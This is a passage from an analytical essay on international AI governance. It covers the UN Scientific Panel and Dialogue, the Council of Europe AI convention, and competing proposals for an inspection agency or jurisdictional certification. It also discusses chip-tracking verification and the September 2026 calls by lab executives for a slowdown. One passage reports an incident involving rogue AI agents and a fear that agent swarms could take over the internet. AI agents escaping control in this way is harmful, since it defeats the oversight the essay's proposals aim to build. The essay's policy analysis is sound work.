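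It is less well suited to what Dias wanted, which was for the UN to use the Panel and the Dialogue to foster discussion of how international law applies to agents. Dias quoted the references to human rights and human oversight in the Dialogue's mandate, but these are two of seven items for a meeting that lasts at most two days and produces only a summary by its co-chairs. Governments will make their first attempt at agreement in connection with the 2027 session in New York, whose co-chairs must consult them on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

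### What the Framework Convention requires

The Council of Europe was already negotiating a treaty when Dias and Sagoo asked whether one was necessary, though their article does not mention the negotiations. The Council's 46 members wrote the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico. The convention binds the EU and the states that ratify it, but places no duties directly on companies.

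Governments must apply the whole treaty to their own use of AI and to its use by contractors acting on their behalf. They must assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and keep records that allow people to contest decisions made with AI. People must be able to complain to an authority and, where appropriate, be told when they are dealing with an AI system. The treaty doesn't ban any uses of AI, but governments must consider whether some need a moratorium or a ban.

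For the rest of the private sector, each party must "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so. It can either apply the treaty's main chapters to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which, according to the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), may be voluntary and need not involve new legislation. Norway chose to apply the treaty to companies and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the main chapters through its existing AI Act, so ratification probably adds little to what companies there must already do.

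The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research on systems not yet available for use. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exception a "blanket exemption". That description is accurate for the treaty's own obligations, but security agencies must still obey other international law, including human rights treaties. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It also covers a government's civilian use of systems that have security uses too.

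In the election example, these limits leave the gap in Dias and Sagoo's argument open. The treaty requires parties to protect their own democratic processes, and the explanatory report mentions cybersecurity measures against foreign interference as one way to do it. But a party whose intelligence service runs fake videos in another country's campaign could invoke the security exception. It would still have to respect international law and "its democratic institutions", which most naturally means its own, not the targeted country's. Whether the operation was lawful would again depend on the principle of non-intervention and the disputed meaning of coercion.

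Compliance depends largely on the parties themselves. Each must set up an independent domestic body with enough power and resources to oversee the treaty, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The Conference can discuss problems and recommend interpretations. Parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. The treaty creates no court or penalties, and a party can leave with about three months' notice.

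### Signatures, ratifications and the risk of dilution

In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They were 15 Council of Europe members, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. A Council of Europe brochure gives the same totals and lists "all G7 members" among the signatories. This is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, which have not signed separately.

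The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, so four more are needed, including three from member states. Even if all four arrived in mid-December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027, because there is a waiting period of at least three months. Countries that took no part in the negotiations cannot join until the treaty is in force, and they will then need an invitation agreed to by every existing party. The treaty is therefore much less open than the UN Dialogue to the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count.

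In *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Marc Rotenberg (2025), who took part in drafting the treaty, expected the United States to have a large influence on whether other non-European states joined. He noted that the State Department had strongly supported the treaty under President Biden. The United States then turned against global governance of AI, but this did not stop Canada and Japan from signing three weeks after Donald Trump took office, or Uruguay from signing in September 2025. American hostility may yet affect other countries' willingness to ratify.

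Just Security's writers have written little about the treaty. In February 2024, Trager briefly mentioned that the Council of Europe was drafting principles meant to have legal force. Apt reported that Alain Berset, the Council's Secretary General, had invited states at the UN to sign what Apt called the first legally binding global treaty on AI, but did not explain its contents or mention that it was not yet in force. Dias's October 2025 article on international law and AI discusses UNESCO, OECD and G7 principles and the debate about new agreements. It does not mention the Framework Convention, which is strange because the treaty had been open for signature for more than a year.

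It also means that Dias never tested the 2024 warning about diluted standards against the Council of Europe treaty, the obvious case. The warning was largely wrong about existing rights, because nothing in the treaty's final text may limit rights that people already have under national or international law, and parties may always give more protection. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty is meant neither to create new human rights nor to weaken existing ones. It adds procedures for applying existing rights to AI, such as risk assessments and complaints, which are close to the extra detail that Dias and Sagoo thought existing law might need.

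States diluted the Council of Europe's AI treaty as they negotiated it. During the negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2024) circulated a joint letter warning of a "hollowed-out Convention" and asking for equal coverage of public bodies and companies. The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty to them in full. The negotiators kept the separate treatment. In EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), ECNL concluded that the result had fallen short of its goals. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected the exemptions for security and most private activity to limit the treaty's effect.

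These critics compare the treaty with a stronger one that governments had declined to write. On paper, its weak rules for companies remove no protection that would exist without the treaty. The treaty could still weaken protections less directly, because a government accused of failing to control a harmful AI company could cite it as evidence that voluntary measures are enough. The clause protecting existing rights is a good answer to that argument, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

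Dias and Sagoo's other worry, that a treaty would be slow, has proved more accurate. The Council's parliamentary assembly called for a legal framework in 2019, and its member governments adopted the text in May 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared. This is not unusual for the Council. Rotenberg compares the treaty with the Council's data protection convention, which opened for signature in January 1981, entered into force in 1985 and eventually drew 55 ratifications. At that pace, the AI treaty would enter into force in late 2028 or in 2029.

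## Proposals for an international AI institution

Neither the UN's Scientific Panel nor the Council of Europe's treaty lets outsiders check what happens inside an AI company. Since 2023, Just Security's contributors have disagreed about whether a stronger institution is possible and whether it should inspect AI companies or only the governments that regulate them.

### Chesterman's agency

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argued for a global agency in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, which Just Security published two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. Companies and governments had been publishing principles for AI since about 2016, but companies were releasing more powerful products ever more quickly while cutting or sidelining their safety teams. He blamed this on the growing power of companies, governments' fear of regulating them, and the weakness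 of global institutions.

Chesterman's figures on corporate power are dated, but they show how early AI development shifted from universities to companies. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014. By 2022, companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked, and private investment in AI was eighteen times its 2013 level. The US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs were going into industry, up from about 20 percent two decades earlier. One result was that products reached the public sooner after the research behind them, which made users "both beta-testers and guinea pigs".

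Governments could regulate these companies, but most worry that strict rules would drive innovation abroad. They also face a dilemma that David Collingridge described decades ago. A new technology is easy to control at first, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it down, and by the time the harms are clear, control is slow and expensive. Chesterman found it telling that no major jurisdiction had banned research on general AI, despite warnings that it could threaten humanity's existence. Acting together would ease governments' fear of losing business to other countries, but their record on climate change gave little reason to expect them to cooperate.

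Chesterman's proposal, first made in 2021, is an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the IAEA system, countries get help with the peaceful uses of nuclear technology in return for promising not to make weapons with it. An AI agency would offer a similar exchange and help enforce red lines against the most dangerous uses. Chesterman sees weaponized AI and AI that nobody can contain as the obvious candidates for those red lines. The article doesn't say how inspections would work or what would happen to a government that crossed a line.

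Chesterman notes that nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and particular materials, whereas "AI" is a vague term for a wide range of uses. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and he expects weaponized AI to be neither. Companies dominate the field, but international organizations have little room for them as direct participants. Governments could therefore "broaden the table or shrink the companies". Chesterman writes that only China had succeeded in breaking up its technology companies, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value.

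Chesterman suggests that the greatest flaw in the analogy with the IAEA may be the absence of an AI Hiroshima. Governments negotiated the IAEA while people still felt the effects of the atomic bombings, and AI had caused nothing comparable. But even the bombings did not persuade the two leading powers to accept strong international control. In 1946, less than a year after them, the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA followed only in 1957, with much weaker powers.

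Calls for an "IAEA for AI" have nevertheless continued. Chesterman counted the UN Secretary-General and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the idea's supporters in 2023. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Altman said the world "urgently" needed something like it, as Cyrus Hodes reported in Just Security. Altman stressed the ability to respond quickly to changing circumstances, which differs from the IAEA's task of verifying that nobody is building nuclear weapons.

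### Trager's alternative

Robert Trager thinks many people who invoke the IAEA misunderstand what it does. On Just Security's podcast in February 2024, he explained that the agency enforces the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It does little to regulate relations between the declared nuclear powers. Yet people who want an IAEA for AI usually have in mind a body that would govern the United States, China and other major AI powers.

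This objection is strong against anyone who hopes to restrain the leaders, but weaker against Chesterman, who was partly concerned with countries that cannot yet build dangerous AI but soon might. Trager also sees promise in non-proliferation, particularly for autonomous weapons, because the world would be more dangerous if many countries had swarms of them than if only a few did.

Trager's other objection is that inspections could leak secrets. An international inspector who visited OpenAI's offices and data centres could learn things that other governments would want to know, and people have long suspected that the IAEA's staff includes spies. Because advanced AI has military as well as civilian uses, Trager called such an inspection "a highly proliferating moment" and doubted that security officials in a leading AI country would allow it.

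This reflects a pessimistic view of arms control. Trager knows of no convincing case in which major powers limited the development of a technology for which they had no military substitute. The ban on biological weapons is not such a case, because the Nixon administration already had nuclear weapons and considered them better. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a possible counterexample, because the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their own missile defences. But both could still deter an attack with nuclear missiles, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

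Trager therefore prefers jurisdictional certification, which keeps foreigners out of the labs. Each government inspects its own AI companies, and an international body checks whether the government regulates them properly. Trager cites the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. All three assess how governments apply common standards to airlines, ships or banks.

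A more detailed version of the scheme, from 2023, backs certification with trade restrictions. Certified countries could refuse imports from uncertified countries if AI was used to make the goods, and could refuse to sell those countries specialized chips and other inputs. The scheme covers only civilian AI, on the reasoning that governments already accept this kind of regulation in other civilian industries, while military arms control will take longer.

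Trager acknowledges that poorer countries might fear they could never meet the standards, but points out that the aviation and maritime bodies run large programmes to help governments improve their regulation. Trager also thinks that countries without leading AI companies will struggle to get access to the technology, or a say in it, without a global framework.

### A skipped safety test

The two institutional models would work differently in practice. Suppose international rules require every leading lab to test whether a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a lab that has fallen behind schedule releases its model without running the test.

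Chesterman's article gives no inspection procedure, so the IAEA's practice is the best guide. The host government would declare its labs and models, and inspectors would visit to check the declarations. They would discover the omission when they asked for the test results. If the lab gave them a fabricated report, they would need to look at its computer logs and probably test the model themselves. International staff would then be examining one of the world's most valuable trade secrets, which Trager expects governments to prevent.

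If the inspectors confirmed the breach, the agency could report the host government to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA did with Iran in 2006. The Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can both veto them, so a case involving a lab in California or Hangzhou would probably go no further.

Under jurisdictional certification, the national regulator would be responsible for finding the missing test. International auditors would later examine the regulator's legal powers, staff, inspection records and penalties, but would not need to see the model. The country would keep its certificate if the regulator had caught and punished the lab. If the regulator had missed the breach, the auditors could easily miss it too. They might notice that the regulator never checked anyone's tests, but by then the model could have been in public use for years.

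Chesterman's agency would be more likely to discover a skipped test, but governments are more likely to agree to Trager's scheme. Neither proposal has a good way to punish a powerful host country. If the United States lost its certificate, other countries could refuse to buy American AI, but many of them would suffer more than the United States would.

The Financial Action Task Force shows how such pressure works on a large country. In 2016 the task force found that the United States did not meet its standard for identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law on the subject in 2021, and its reporting rules took effect in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from them. International criticism probably helped bring the law about, but it did not prevent the exemption, which removed most of the law's effect.

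Limiting the scheme to civilian AI creates another difficulty, because many leading labs sell the same models to companies and armed forces. A government that wanted to protect its lab could exempt an untested model by declaring it a military project.

### Verification without giving away secrets

After the Paris summit, Brianna Rosen hoped that mechanisms in AI hardware could eventually let rivals verify an agreement. Chips are physical objects, and developers need very large numbers of them to train an advanced model, so an outsider could in principle track them without learning how the model works. Chesterman had also noted the appeal of regulating hardware, but added that the most prominent example so far was American export controls against China. A rival may be reluctant to accept monitoring of chips that Washington has tried to keep from it.

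*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines a treaty centered on chip tracking. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, and tracking would show whether countries were complying. According to the proposal, tracking could still expose sensitive information.

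Hardware monitoring would help only partly with the skipped test. Other governments could use it to learn that the lab had trained a model large enough to require a test under the rules, but not whether the lab had carried out the test honestly. Rosen's idea therefore suits a limit on model size better than a rule about how companies must test their models.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for better technology, and that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies now. This directly challenges Trager, who thought security officials would refuse such access. As the article's title suggests, the obstacle is political willingness, which is also the hardest thing to obtain.

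*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a compromise. Above a set amount of computation, labs would undergo audits of their models, security and management. The international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. In the hypothetical case, this might stop the lab before release. But the American institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so Washington would first have to give it much more authority. Martin and Kelly also argue for outside audits.

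### The case for competition

Other Just Security contributors doubt that control should be the main aim. Matthew Mittelsteadt and Keegan McBride made this case in "Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race", which came out on 17 September 2024, two days before the UN's Advisory Body published its final report. An article by McBride and Dean Ball that November made a similar argument.

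If success depends on moving faster than China, any international inspection is a drawback, because each required test takes time and a government cannot be sure that its rival is accepting the same delay. Open models add a further difficulty, because an agency cannot recall a model once a lab has released it for anyone to copy. Withdrawing a certificate from the lab's home country will not remove the copies.

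Competition and common standards can still coexist. Airlines compete under international safety rules, which help them by giving passengers and foreign governments reason to trust their aircraft. A certificate could do the same for AI companies that want to sell abroad. The comparison fails if governments think the leader in AI will gain a lasting military advantage, since no airline gives its home country anything similar. Trager's scheme depends on treating advanced AI as a civilian industry, while people who describe a race treat it as a contest for national power. Much of the disagreement is about which view is more accurate.

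### The warnings of September 2026

The companies' own position changed sharply in 2026. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei pointed to a recent incident involving rogue AI agents, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet.

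Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that all four of the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei also wanted democratic countries to set safety standards together and then coordinate with authoritarian governments. But Anthropic's head of public policy asked Washington to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Both requests could serve safety, but the chip ban would give Beijing less reason to cooperate.

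Four days later, Harold Hongju Koh and Beatrice Walton responded in Just Security with "September 12th's Red Alert". They treat the executives' warnings as a call to their own profession, and argue that the warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Dias and Sagoo took a less urgent position in early 2024, when they wanted states to work out how existing law applied before considering a treaty.

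The warnings also complicate Chesterman's account of 2023, in which the actors with the most power to regulate AI had the least interest in doing so, because the companies were now asking for limits. Chesterman had suspected that large companies wanted friendly rules that would burden their competitors, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of much the same. Trager gave a more generous explanation on the podcast, and it fits the events of September better. He said some executives trust themselves to build AI safely but worry about what other companies will do, so they want rules that bind everyone.

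Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do so too. By mid-November, both companies had announced arrangements with outside evaluators. These arrangements show that a lab can let outsiders in when it wants to, but they don't answer Trager's worry about secrets, because an evaluator that a company chooses is different from an international inspector whom its government has to admit.

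### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

President Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown and lashed out at Anthropic, according to Kahn's *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026). ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Days before Amodei's essay, Faegre Drinker's legal briefing *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) noted that the United States had secured a G20 agreement on light-touch regulation of AI. Because the administration seeks light rules at home and abroad and rejected global governance in New Delhi, it is unlikely to accept Chesterman's inspectors or Trager's auditors.

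Altman, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio were among the speakers who took the warnings to the Security Council on 23 September. Altman told the ambassadors that "we could lose control of the future to AI". António Guterres had told the General Assembly that week that humanity must govern AI "before it governs us". Hendrix (2026), in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, contrasted these speeches with a very different mood in Washington.

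China is more willing to support international institutions, at least in public. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But Beijing presented it mainly as a way to share AI's benefits and coordinate policy, so the proposal gives little evidence of whether China would let foreigners inspect its labs. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in a Brookings discussion of the summer's AI meetings, saw a widening divide between the two countries. If each builds institutions that the other avoids, even a well-designed inspection system would cover only part of frontier AI development.

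In July 2026, Chesterman and Hall (2026) adapted the proposal to this situation in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, arguing that a new agency should start without Washington and Beijing if necessary. Both had served on the UN's Advisory Body. They were responding partly to Altman, who had proposed a US-led forum on AI a few days earlier without mentioning the UN. They want countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore to begin the work with scientists, civil society and willing companies, and to seek wider membership later.

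The new agency would also do less than the one Chesterman described in 2023. It would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments regulate, and share information about serious risks. It would not license every model, and the article does not mention red lines or a bargain like the IAEA's. The proposal therefore avoids many of the objections to the nuclear comparison, but it also no longer promises enforcement.

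Such an agency could write the test that the lab in the hypothetical case skipped, and warn its members if it learned of the omission. It would have no right to enter a lab in the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are. Its members could still bar companies from selling untested models in their markets, which would put part of Trager's scheme into effect without either country's consent. They would have to accept going without some of the world's best models whenever a developer refused testing.
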